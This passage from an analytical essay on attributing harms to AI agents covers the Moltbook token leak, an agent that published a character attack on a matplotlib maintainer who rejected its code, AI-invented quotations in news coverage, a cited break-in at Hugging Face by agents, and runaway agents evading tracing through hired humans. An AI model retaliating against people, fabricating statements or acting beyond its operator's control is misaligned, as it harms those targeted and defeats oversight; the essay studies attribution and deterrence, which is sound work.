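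An account's credentials were also weak evidence of who wrote a post. Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, exposing about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to prove their identity. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent or change what it had written. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that an apparent agent could be genuine, hijacked, scripted by a person, or a person. If the message about the power failure had appeared there, investigators could have confirmed which account posted it without learning who wrote it.

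### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character.

Shambaugh collected data on the agent's public activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The post appeared 8 hours into this period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is certainly good evidence that software was doing the work, because a person would have needed to sleep. But the operator could have given an instruction at any point, or told the agent beforehand to attack anyone who rejected its code. Shambaugh acknowledges that the data did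 not show whether the operator had directed the post.

The agent's own statements were no more useful. In a later comment, it wrote that after the incident its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh rightly thought people should not rely on the comment.

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, apologised, and called the project a "social experiment". By this account, the operator had not asked for the post or read it before the agent published it. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and switched between several AI models.

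That account may well be true, and it fits the activity data, but an operator who had ordered the post would say the same thing. Passing Shambaugh's test with the key would prove that the operator controlled the agent's account, but not that they hadn't ordered the post. Past versions of the agent's standing instructions, which Shambaugh had asked to see, and the operator's messages to the agent would be better evidence. If the operator supplied those records, investigators could compare them with the model hosts' logs, although those logs may be split among several companies because the agent switched between models.

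In its coverage of the same incident, the news site Ars Technica mistakenly published quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. In this case, the reporter who had used the AI apologised and took responsibility, so nobody had to investigate whether the software or the person was at fault.

### The outages of November 2026

Backus (2026), in *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, that it saw no evidence of a cyberattack and that the outages appeared to be unrelated. Mullin later suggested on television that AI might be behind them. The theory he repeated came from one unnamed person, with no logs and no particular AI system identified, so investigators had nothing to test.

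Two weeks later, on 30 November, L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, gave a much more specific explanation for the grounded flights. It said that two types of router were incompatible. A recent change from copper wire to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse, and the network soon had more messages than it could handle, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

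The FAA had an interest in clearing SMART, the AI system it had introduced days earlier. L3Harris had a reason to blame SMART, because the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had publicly accused the company of incompetence (Tangermann, 2026, *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*). L3Harris blamed the routers instead, which makes the FAA's denial that SMART was responsible more believable.

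The parties still disagree about who was at fault. On 1 December the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the cause was a "bad installation" (ABC News, 2026, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*). The technology company HPE said its device, which L3Harris had installed, had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The FAA was still evaluating its preliminary analysis (Wilkinson, 2026, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). Its final report could divide the blame differently, but none of these accounts includes AI among the causes.

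The evidence on the other outages is thinner. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that it did not stem from "AI / agents", according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft sells AI agents, so it had an incentive to deny that they were involved, and outsiders have not seen its logs. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

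AI may have contributed indirectly to an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA). AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to install fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some of the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after this work. If nobody would otherwise have found the flaws so soon, AI was a but-for cause of the outage. But people decided when and how to install the fixes, and leaving the flaws unfixed could have been worse. Saying that "AI caused the outage" would be true only in this weak sense and would mislead people about who should answer for it.

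### Deaths in military strikes

People have also blamed AI for deaths in war, where the armed forces hold most of the evidence. The claim that an AI carried out the strike on the school in Minab fails the capability test, because Maven only recommends targets. The claim that Maven recommended the school is plausible, and Bloomberg's reporting supports it.

The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States. The Pentagon's unpublished records could show when the site was added to the target list, what Maven displayed about it, who reviewed the recommendation and how long they spent on it. The records might also show whether analysts had chosen the site before Maven recommended it, in which case the software might have made no difference. Until outsiders can examine such records, officials can protect either the analysts or the software by blaming the other.

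Wreckage from the July drone strike in Zaporizhzhia might show what targeting software the drone carried, but Russian forces would hold any record of what its operators had told it to attack.

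## Tracing deaths from disease, chemicals or failed infrastructure back to an agent

Most of the evidence on tracing AI agents comes from computer intrusions, where the victim's machines record much of what the intruder did. When people die of an infection or a poison, investigators start with the bodies. An agent that had a part in the deaths would have needed people or companies, such as suppliers, couriers and contract laboratories, to do the physical work, and some of them might not have known what they were helping with. Past investigations of biological and chemical attacks give a rough idea of how far back investigators can trace such a chain of people and companies.

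### Was it an attack at all?

Investigators rarely have proof of how an outbreak began. In 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella, and health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Members of a religious commune had contaminated the food on purpose, but this came to light only after their leader publicly accused some of his followers a year later. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed tainted meat. Scientists who later mapped the cases found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

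Investigators cannot always establish the source of an outbreak. The biosecurity scholar Koblentz (2024) told the US Senate that the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 was still disputed after more than four years. The two main explanations, he said, were natural spread from animals and an accidental laboratory release.

Software can search DNA for signs of genetic engineering, but it makes mistakes. When the developers of one tool, *Synsor*, ran it on 517 DNA fragments from four natural yeast strains, it wrongly classified 16 as engineered. That is only 3.1 percent, but every strain had at least three false alarms, so an incautious investigator would have suspected all four. A clean result doesn't rule out engineering either, because, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) notes, some ways of altering an organism leave no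 detectable trace.

Failures of infrastructure are usually easier to classify, because grid equipment records its own switching. After electricity failed across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, many people suspected a cyberattack. Seven weeks later the Spanish government attributed the blackout to a loss of voltage control and said it had found no sign of an attack. In the winter power failure, switching records could show fairly soon whether a command had opened the breaker. If an agent had instead hired a contractor to fit a faulty part, the records would show only that the part failed.

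An early mistake can be costly. If officials decide that deaths were natural, nobody asks suppliers or model hosts to preserve their records.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The letters carried the date of the September 11 attacks and praised Allah, and two of them gave the return address of a school that did not exist.

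The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at an army laboratory in Maryland. If so, the letters' wording was a false flag. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 hours of work. Investigators interviewed over 10,000 witnesses and considered more than 1,000 possible suspects. In the early years they did not know whether they were looking for a state, a terrorist organisation or one person.

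The bacteria belonged to a strain called Ames, which laboratories in several countries held. The FBI collected samples from those laboratories and tested them for mutations that scientists had found in the spores from the letters. By 2007 it had concluded that those spores descended from a batch that Ivins had created and looked after, kept in a flask labelled RMR-1029. Few people had had access to the flask, so investigators could check each person's alibi, laboratory records and emails. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no jury heard the case.

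Before the FBI identified the flask, investigators suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill. He had worked at the same institute, had access to the Ames strain there, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax. The Justice Department later excluded him because he never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

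The FBI also asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its methods. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The FBI's instructions to laboratories had also been too imprecise to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way. The council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

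The FBI answered in the US Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* that the investigation as a whole had decided the case, and that "rarely does science alone solve an investigation." That is fair, but it is somewhat at odds with the department's earlier statement that investigators had "conclusively determined" the source.

The genetic work led investigators to a flask, but they needed ordinary police work to identify the sender. An AI agent would not appear on a list of people with access to a flask, although someone it had hired or deceived might. The reviewers also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the sender needed, so investigators could not have told from the spores whether the sender had expert help from a colleague or an AI.

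A similar investigation would probably move faster now, because sequencing is far cheaper. Sequencing the anthrax genome to a satisfactory standard would have cost about $500,000 at the time, according to *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020).

### Recognising a laboratory by its design habits

The anthrax in the letters was not genetically engineered. When an organism has been engineered, investigators can also look for the designer's habits. Genetic engineers choose among many standard parts and ways of writing the same gene, and even common choices can form a distinctive combination. Genetic engineering attribution uses machine learning to recognise these combinations and predict which laboratory designed a sequence.

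Researchers have mostly trained their models on plasmids, small DNA molecules that laboratories use as tools and share through a repository called Addgene. The model learns from thousands of plasmids, each labelled with the laboratory that deposited it. Given a new plasmid, it ranks the laboratories from most to least likely to be its source.

In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) identified the correct laboratory less than half the time. Alley and colleagues did much better two years later. In *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) improved the result again with a method that also shows which pieces of DNA led to the match, so that an expert can check them. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues,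 2022) describes a public competition in 2020 that produced the best of these results.

| Method | Correct laboratory ranked first | Correct laboratory in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

(Nielsen and Voigt used an older and smaller set of plasmids, so their figures are not strictly comparable.)

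Ruling laboratories out can be as useful as naming one. Crook and colleagues calculated how long a list of candidates has to be to include the right laboratory 99 percent of the time. The combined model had to list 177 of the 1,314 categories, whereas the best earlier model had to list 898.

The competition models' confidence scores were a poor guide to their accuracy. For three of the four prizewinners, confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. Alley and colleagues got the error down to 1.6 points in their own model with a simple adjustment. A court might reasonably prefer their model, because courts need to know how much weight to give a match.

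A real attack would be much harder to trace than a plasmid in a public collection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the training data, and that few engineered pathogen genomes are public. Tracing may still work with small collections. In *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and colleagues, 2021), a method using only a tenth of the sequences still put the right laboratory in its top ten 76 percent of the time. But *Safety by design* notes that nobody knows how well such methods work if a laboratory switches to an unfamiliar organism.

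A model can also identify only the laboratories in its training data. If investigators think there is a 50 percent chance that the data include the designer's laboratory, the chance that the model's top ten includes the right one would fall from 95 to about 48 percent, even if the model performed as well as it did in the competition.

For secret laboratories, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests predicting the country rather than the laboratory, since neighbouring laboratories may share habits. Alley and colleagues identified the right country for 76 percent of plasmids from outside the United States. This method might work less well if a secret laboratory's staff trained abroad.

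### When an AI does the designing

These methods assume that each designer has distinctive habits. If a genomic language model, an AI that writes DNA sequences, produces the design, any distinctive patterns may come from the model and appear in all its users' designs. A model might also imitate designs in its training data, so the evidence could point to an innocent laboratory. The published accuracy figures do not show how often that would happen.

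One remedy is to watermark the sequences a model generates. The model slightly favours certain choices according to a secret key, and anyone with the key can later test whether those choices appear too often to be chance. Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, tried this on two genomic models. They detected the mark in all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, and estimated that the test would wrongly flag no more than 0.85 percent of unmarked ones. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Someone running their own copy of an open-weight model could also leave the watermark out.

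A watermark normally identifies the model, not its user. A host could give each customer a separate key but, as in a canary search, even a low false-match rate could implicate many innocent customers. *GenoTrace* (2026), which describes another watermark for genomic models, warns about false accusations and calls for human oversight when the consequences are serious.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends that the United States invest in reference databases, laboratory-of-origin methods and tools that distinguish natural from AI-generated sequences. Those tools would help investigators recognise a sequence designed by AI, but an agent could have used the design model as one tool among many. Investigators would have to look for evidence of the agent's role in transcripts and orders, because the DNA would not show it.

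### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans such weapons. At first, its inspectors could establish only whether an attack had happened. After Russia vetoed a joint mission with the United Nations, member states set up a team in 2018 to identify the perpetrators, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

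The team's work has been slow. An attack on Douma killed 43 people in April 2018, and inspectors confirmed the use of chemicals in March 2019. In January 2023, after investigating for nearly two years, the team found that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the gas cylinders (Reuters, *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*, 2023).

The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), concerns a chlorine attack that injured at least 35 people in the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, a government unit, dropped the chlorine cylinder. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. Their experts simulated over 40,000 trajectories to test how the cylinder could have reached where it landed.

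The team also tested the former government's position that someone had staged the attack. In one version, somebody had planted a cylinder and the victims were acting. In another, the victims' symptoms were real but the cylinder came from an earlier strike. For every scenario, the team considered whether the people involved were following a chain of command or acting as a "rogue" unit. Investigators of an AI agent would need to consider similar possibilities.

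Syria refused the team entry until the government fell in December 2024. The new authorities allowed full access and handed over documents in September 2025, but local conditions still kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita. By then the team thought a visit would add little, because it already had witnesses, photographs, satellite images and the cylinder, which the OPCW had kept since April 2017. Investigators could therefore manage without visiting the scene, though hardly without the physical remains and people willing to talk.

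The helicopter also made attribution easier, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical but the rebels did not fly helicopters. If an agent had hired a delivery driver instead, the means of delivery would have been much weaker evidence of who was responsible. The OPCW team relies on voluntary cooperation, so it could not force a model host to open its logs.

### From the bodies back to the agent

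Suppose, in another invented case, that 40 people die of poisoning after a public event. An agent ordered the poison through a company and hired a courier to deliver it. The investigation might go like this:

| Step | Useful evidence | Where an agent might appear |
|---|---|---|
| From the bodies to the material | Medical tests and samples from the scene | Nowhere |
| From the material to the supplier | Impurities, packaging and batch numbers | Nowhere |
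| From the supplier to the buyer | Orders, payments and delivery addresses | Automated orders, or messages that a model wrote |
| From the buyer to the agent | The buyer's phone, job platform records and model-host logs | The same text in the platform's records and the host's logs |

For the first half of the investigation, investigators can't tell an agent from a human poisoner. Their best opportunity to trace the agent is in the last row. If the agent wrote a job advert for the courier, both the job platform and the model host should have the advert in their records. Investigators could then use Chocron and colleagues' idea of treating a long, unusual text as a marker to connect the advert to an account, if both companies still had their records.

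An agent's logs might not last until investigators know to ask for them. The FBI needed about six years to settle on the flask it considered the source of the anthrax in the 2001 letters, and a host that kept its logs for six months would have deleted them long before then. Investigators of computer intrusions face this problem too, but they usually know within days or weeks which records to ask for.

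Better purchase records would help investigators. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes screening all DNA orders, verifying customers and making suppliers report failed checks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also recommends mandatory screening, along with identity checks for users of the most powerful biological AI models. Both proposals aim mainly at prevention, but they would also give investigators a name to start from. That name could still belong to a customer whose identity somebody had stolen, or to a contract laboratory that believed its client was legitimate.

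### People who work for an agent without knowing it

Agents can already hire people. RentAHuman, a website that connects agents with human workers, had more than 11,000 job adverts when Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* described it. One agent helping to run a convention paid a person to bring more beer.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and identified six kinds of abuse, including credential fraud. It also found that 99 of the tasks, about a third, had come through channels meant for software. The platform's records could therefore show investigators that a program had posted a job but, as on Moltbook, not whether the idea came from an agent or a person.

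Using a human proxy does not always prevent investigators from tracing an attack to the people behind it. In February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died. Both said they had thought they were taking part in a prank show. They had met the men who recruited them, and airport cameras had filmed several North Korean suspects, who left Malaysia the same day. Investigators learned a good deal from the women, who were witnesses as well as suspects.

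A courier hired by an agent would have less to tell investigators, having met nobody. The courier could hand over messages and payment details, which might lead to the platform account, but probably could not say whether they had been writing to a person or a machine. Investigators are most likely to get no further than the account if it is in a stranger's name and no host has a matching log.

English criminal law treats someone who commits a crime without knowing the facts that make it one as an innocent agent, and the planner as the principal offender. The legal researcher Krook, whose argument appears in Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, thinks this doctrine will matter when an AI divides a criminal plan into harmless-looking jobs for different workers. Prosecutors would still need a human planner to charge. The doctrine would work fairly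 well if a militant group had told the AI to kill, since the group would be the planner, but it would help little if the AI had formed the plan itself.

The chance of tracing the whole chain can be low even when each step is likely to succeed. If investigators had an 80 percent chance of completing each of the four steps in the table, and the steps were independent, they would reach the agent only 41 percent of the time. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because investigators can also start from the agent's end of the chain. A host might notice a suspicious conversation, or an informant might name the operator, before anyone had identified the supplier.

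### What officials wanted to know in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises that explored how American officials might respond to an AI-designed disease. The 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

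The participants debated whether AI merely made existing biological threats worse or changed them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular groups. They also considered what should trigger escalation. Their recommendations depended on how they answered these questions, and knowing the origin of the virus would help with all of them. A government can hardly focus on the right group if it does not know who made the virus, and an accident calls for a different response from an attack.

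Their highest priority, though, was better biological surveillance and early warning. That makes sense during a pandemic, when detecting the next outbreak may save more lives than identifying who caused the first. Surveillance also helps with attribution, because early samples and case locations can show where an outbreak began, as they eventually did in Sverdlovsk. They also proposed stronger intelligence and counterintelligence, which could help identify the people involved.

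Attribution was more prominent in a companion exercise about a cyberattack by rogue agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that it emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

### A trial with harmless parcels

There is no public case of investigators tracing deaths through hired people to an AI agent, but researchers could safely test whether most of that chain can be traced. They could have several hundred boxes of marked sand delivered to a warehouse through suppliers, couriers and job platforms that had agreed to take part. People would place half of the orders and agents would place the rest, with some agents running on commercial hosts and others on private machines.

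Investigators would receive only a box, and would have to work out who had ordered it and whether an agent was involved. Some would start after a week, others after six months or two years. The organisers would record successes, false accusations and the step at which each failed investigation stopped. If investigators who started after a week did well but those who started after two years did badly, the obvious remedy would be to keep records for longer. If even those who started after a week repeatedly failed to trace the box past the courier, job platforms would need to know more about their customers.

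Genetic attribution needs a separate test, using harmless sequences from laboratories deliberately left out of the training data and harmless sequences designed by AI models. A useful system would have to report "none of these laboratories" when that was true, instead of naming the closest match.

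## Does uncertain attribution weaken deterrence?

A government that needs years to trace an attack can still punish whoever was behind it, and the prospect of punishment may deter other attackers. That threat is weaker if attackers expect that nobody will trace an agent back to them or that someone else will get the blame.

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty, such as prison for burglary, so it requires knowing whom to punish. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a good lock deters burglars even if the owner never learns who tried the door.

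### When a threat of punishment works

Punishment deters people only if attacking makes them more likely to suffer it. Someone who expects the same punishment either way may as well attack. A rational attacker therefore holds back if:

penalty × (chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent) > gain from attacking

Suppose a state would gain 10 units from causing the winter power failure and lose 40 if the victim retaliated. If it expects a 50 percent chance of retaliation when guilty and 10 percent when innocent, attacking adds 40 × 0.4 = 16 to its expected losses. That is more than the gain, so the threat deters the state. If the chance when guilty is still 50 percent but the chance when innocent is 30 percent, attacking adds only 40 × 0.2 = 8, and the threat fails.

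| Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Penalty | Expected loss from attacking | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40 | 16 | 10 | Yes |
| 50% | 30% | 40 | 8 | 10 | No |
| 70% | 50% | 40 | 8 | 10 | No |
| 50% | 30% | 60 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| 50% | 30% | 40 | 8 | 6 | Yes |

A government cannot make up for poor evidence by punishing people more readily, as the third row shows. If it punishes innocent suspects more often as well as guilty ones, attackers have no more reason to hold back. A harsher penalty can help, as in the fourth row, but innocent people would sometimes receive it too. In the last row, better defences have reduced the gain from 10 to 6, and the weak threat is enough again.

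These chances are the attacker's own estimates. A government with excellent intelligence deters nobody if its enemies believe it cannot trace them.

### Hiding behind a more obvious suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models deterrence when there are several suspects. At most one potential attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The defender gains from retaliating against the guilty party and loses from retaliating against an innocent one.

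A defender can miss an attack, react to one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. Iranian engineers missed Stuxnet for more than a year because they blamed their broken centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers that were the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there.

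The model uses the condition for deterrence given above, with "innocent" meaning that nobody attacked. It adds that a state's chance of being punished depends on how other states behave. Suppose evidence pointing to state B turns up after 70 percent of B's attacks and 30 percent of state A's. If A and B attack equally often, that evidence makes B 70 percent likely to be guilty. If A then attacks three times as often as B, the same evidence makes B only 44 percent likely to be guilty (0.7/(0.7 + 3 × 0.3)). A defender that retaliates only when it is more than 60 percent sure would no longer retaliate against B. B can then attack more freely, and its extra attacks make A somewhat less suspect.

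Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less and some may attack more. They give the example of Olympic Destroyer, in which Russia imitated North Korea, a convenient suspect because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. The case fits the theory but does not test it, because Russia had its own grievance over the Games and might have attacked even without a convenient suspect.

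The theory also suggests that a defender should not watch only its worst enemies. If it blamed every attack on one aggressive state, a quieter state could attack without risk. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for a general audience, warns that an American focus on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to attack and risks retaliation against the wrong party.

A runaway AI agent would be an ideal suspect for other attackers to hide behind, although Baliga and colleagues did not write about AI agents. Threats do not restrain such an agent, so it keeps attacking whatever the defender does. Suppose nine out of ten attacks of a certain kind come from a hostile state and the tenth from a runaway agent, and the evidence looks the same in every case. The defender can be 90 percent sure that the state is behind any given attack. If runaway agents become as active as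 the state, the defender can be only 50 percent sure. AI companies that contain their agents therefore also help governments deter other attackers, because hostile states have one less plausible suspect to blame.

### When better detection makes matters worse

Better detection strengthens deterrence if the defender can also tell who carried out the newly detected attacks, but it can weaken deterrence if those attacks look like someone else's. Baliga and colleagues show this with a hypothetical example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. The table gives the chance of each kind of evidence after an attack.

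| Attacker | No sign of an attack | Evidence pointing to Israel | Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israel, at first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after Iran improves detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Iran gains a third as much from retaliating against the right party as it loses from retaliating against the wrong one, so it retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Each attacker's gain from attacking varies with the occasion. Four times out of five, Israel gains as much as it would lose if Iran retaliated against it, and otherwise it gains half that much. Half the time, Saudi Arabia gains as much as it would lose from retaliation, and otherwise it gains a quarter of that.

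At first, Israel attacks on 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on 50 percent. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is conclusive, since Israeli attacks never produce it. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran is 76 percent sure that Israel attacked, which is just enough to justify retaliation. Iran therefore retaliates in both cases, and each attacker holds back when its gain is small.

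Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran is now only 38 percent sure that Saudi Arabia did it, so it stops retaliating. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Some of its extra attacks look Israeli, so when an attack looks Israeli, Iran's confidence that Israel did it falls from 76 to 62 percent. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

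The collapse is complete partly because Iran was barely sure enough to begin with. The theory shows that better detection can backfire, not that it usually does. Detecting the additional attacks would have done no damage if the evidence from them had pointed to no particular attacker, because Iran could still have trusted its other evidence.

Companies now use AI to spot intrusions faster, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but they cannot always tell whose agent they have found. By this reasoning, they should record such a case as unattributed. Assigning it to the most familiar suspect would make their evidence against that suspect less reliable.

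Seeking more certainty can also weaken deterrence. If American analysts discovered a fragment of code that only North Korean hackers use, they could be certain that an attack containing it was North Korean. But an attack without it would look more like a false alarm than before, so the United States would be less willing to respond. In a numerical example with a single attacker, the attack rate rises from 25 to 33 percent. Something similar could happen with AI agents if investigators came to expect a matching log from a model host and doubted every case without one.

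Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit itself in advance to retaliating, but it should not promise to retaliate more after every kind of evidence. They criticise a proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory, because a server's location shows little about who used it. That objection is even stronger for agents that can rent or break into servers in many countries. (A government that knowingly lets attackers use its territory is a different case.)

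The model assumes that attackers calculate well and know how good the defender's evidence is, and that the defender has a rough idea of how aggressive each suspect is. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how aggressive runaway agents are.

### How often governments identify terrorists

Some evidence suggests that attribution is a smaller problem when many people die. In *The Sham of All Fears*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2013) considered whether a state could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous. No such attack had happened, so they examined a decade of ordinary terrorist attacks.

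In that data, researchers had identified the attackers only 40 to 45 percent of the time overall, according to a review by Leah (2013) in *Article Review 25*. The rate was about three-quarters for attacks that killed at least 100 people, and 97 percent (36 of 37) for attacks that killed 10 or more on the territory of the United States or a major ally. With so few cases, the true rate for this last group could plausibly be as low as 86 percent, which is still high.

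Tracing a group to its sponsor is a separate step, and here Lieber and Press rely more on argument than on counts. A leader, they argue, would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group with a long record of cooperation, and most groups have just one or two sponsors. Among states that sponsor terrorism, they considered Pakistan the only one with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Investigators would therefore start with a very short list. Leah found the argument convincing but noted that Lieber and Press assume the material came from a state rather than from an individual such as the renegade Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

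In *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, an International Security policy brief, Lieber and Press credit the high rates to phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. They think American officials who lament gaps in nuclear forensics are encouraging enemies to believe that anonymous attacks are possible. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) supported building the best possible attribution capabilities but considered the prospects for deterrence uncertain.

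A guilty sponsor might also admit that the weapon was its own and blame someone it did not control. When a reader raised this possibility, Press predicted that an Iranian official who proposed arming Hezbollah and then blaming a rogue commander would be hanged. A leader too cautious to attack openly would hardly stake the country's survival on an enemy's mercy. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* quotes a similar argument that Israel's leaders would be unlikely to let "lingering doubts about sponsorship" prevent harsh retaliation.

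### Do agents change the conditions behind those rates?

Part of the explanation for the high rates still holds. A government would assign many investigators and intelligence officers to a blackout that killed 60 people, whether or not an AI agent was involved. If members of the militant group had planned the attack together and taken money from a state, the same intercepts and informants could expose both the planning and the funding.

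Agents change the short list of suspects more than any other part of the argument. Nuclear material is scarce, but anyone can download an open-weight model. A state could give an attack tool to people it barely trusted, or publish it and wait for somebody to use it, so investigators could no longer assume a long relationship between attacker and sponsor. The list would stay short only if the attack also required something rare, such as secret plans of the grid.

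Agents can also reduce the number of people who know about a plot. A bombing campaign needs recruits, any of whom may talk, but one operator with a few capable agents may need no accomplices. Investigators would then lose the informants and most of the phone calls that helped them solve earlier cases.

A state accused of an attack has a better excuse if it blames a runaway AI agent than if it blames a rogue commander, because it can now cite a real precedent, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The excuse may still not prevent retaliation. After a nuclear explosion, the victim would probably act on strong suspicion, but after a blackout, its allies might ask for proof. The excuse is therefore most useful for attacks that are serious but fall short of war.

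The 97 percent rate is thus a reasonable guide to mass-casualty attacks by organised groups, even if they use agents, but a poor guide to attacks by one careful person running their own model, who can avoid most of the conditions that produced that rate. The rate also includes identifications that come too late to guide an immediate response. US prosecutors took more than two years to charge anyone over Olympic Destroyer, whereas a president may have to decide on a response within days.

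### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND's exercises on a cyberattack by rogue agents show how much officials might want early attribution. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different people each time. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

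The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and had since spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

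In the first turn, participants wanted to know above all who had done it and whether China was involved. The responses they favoured excluded one another:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
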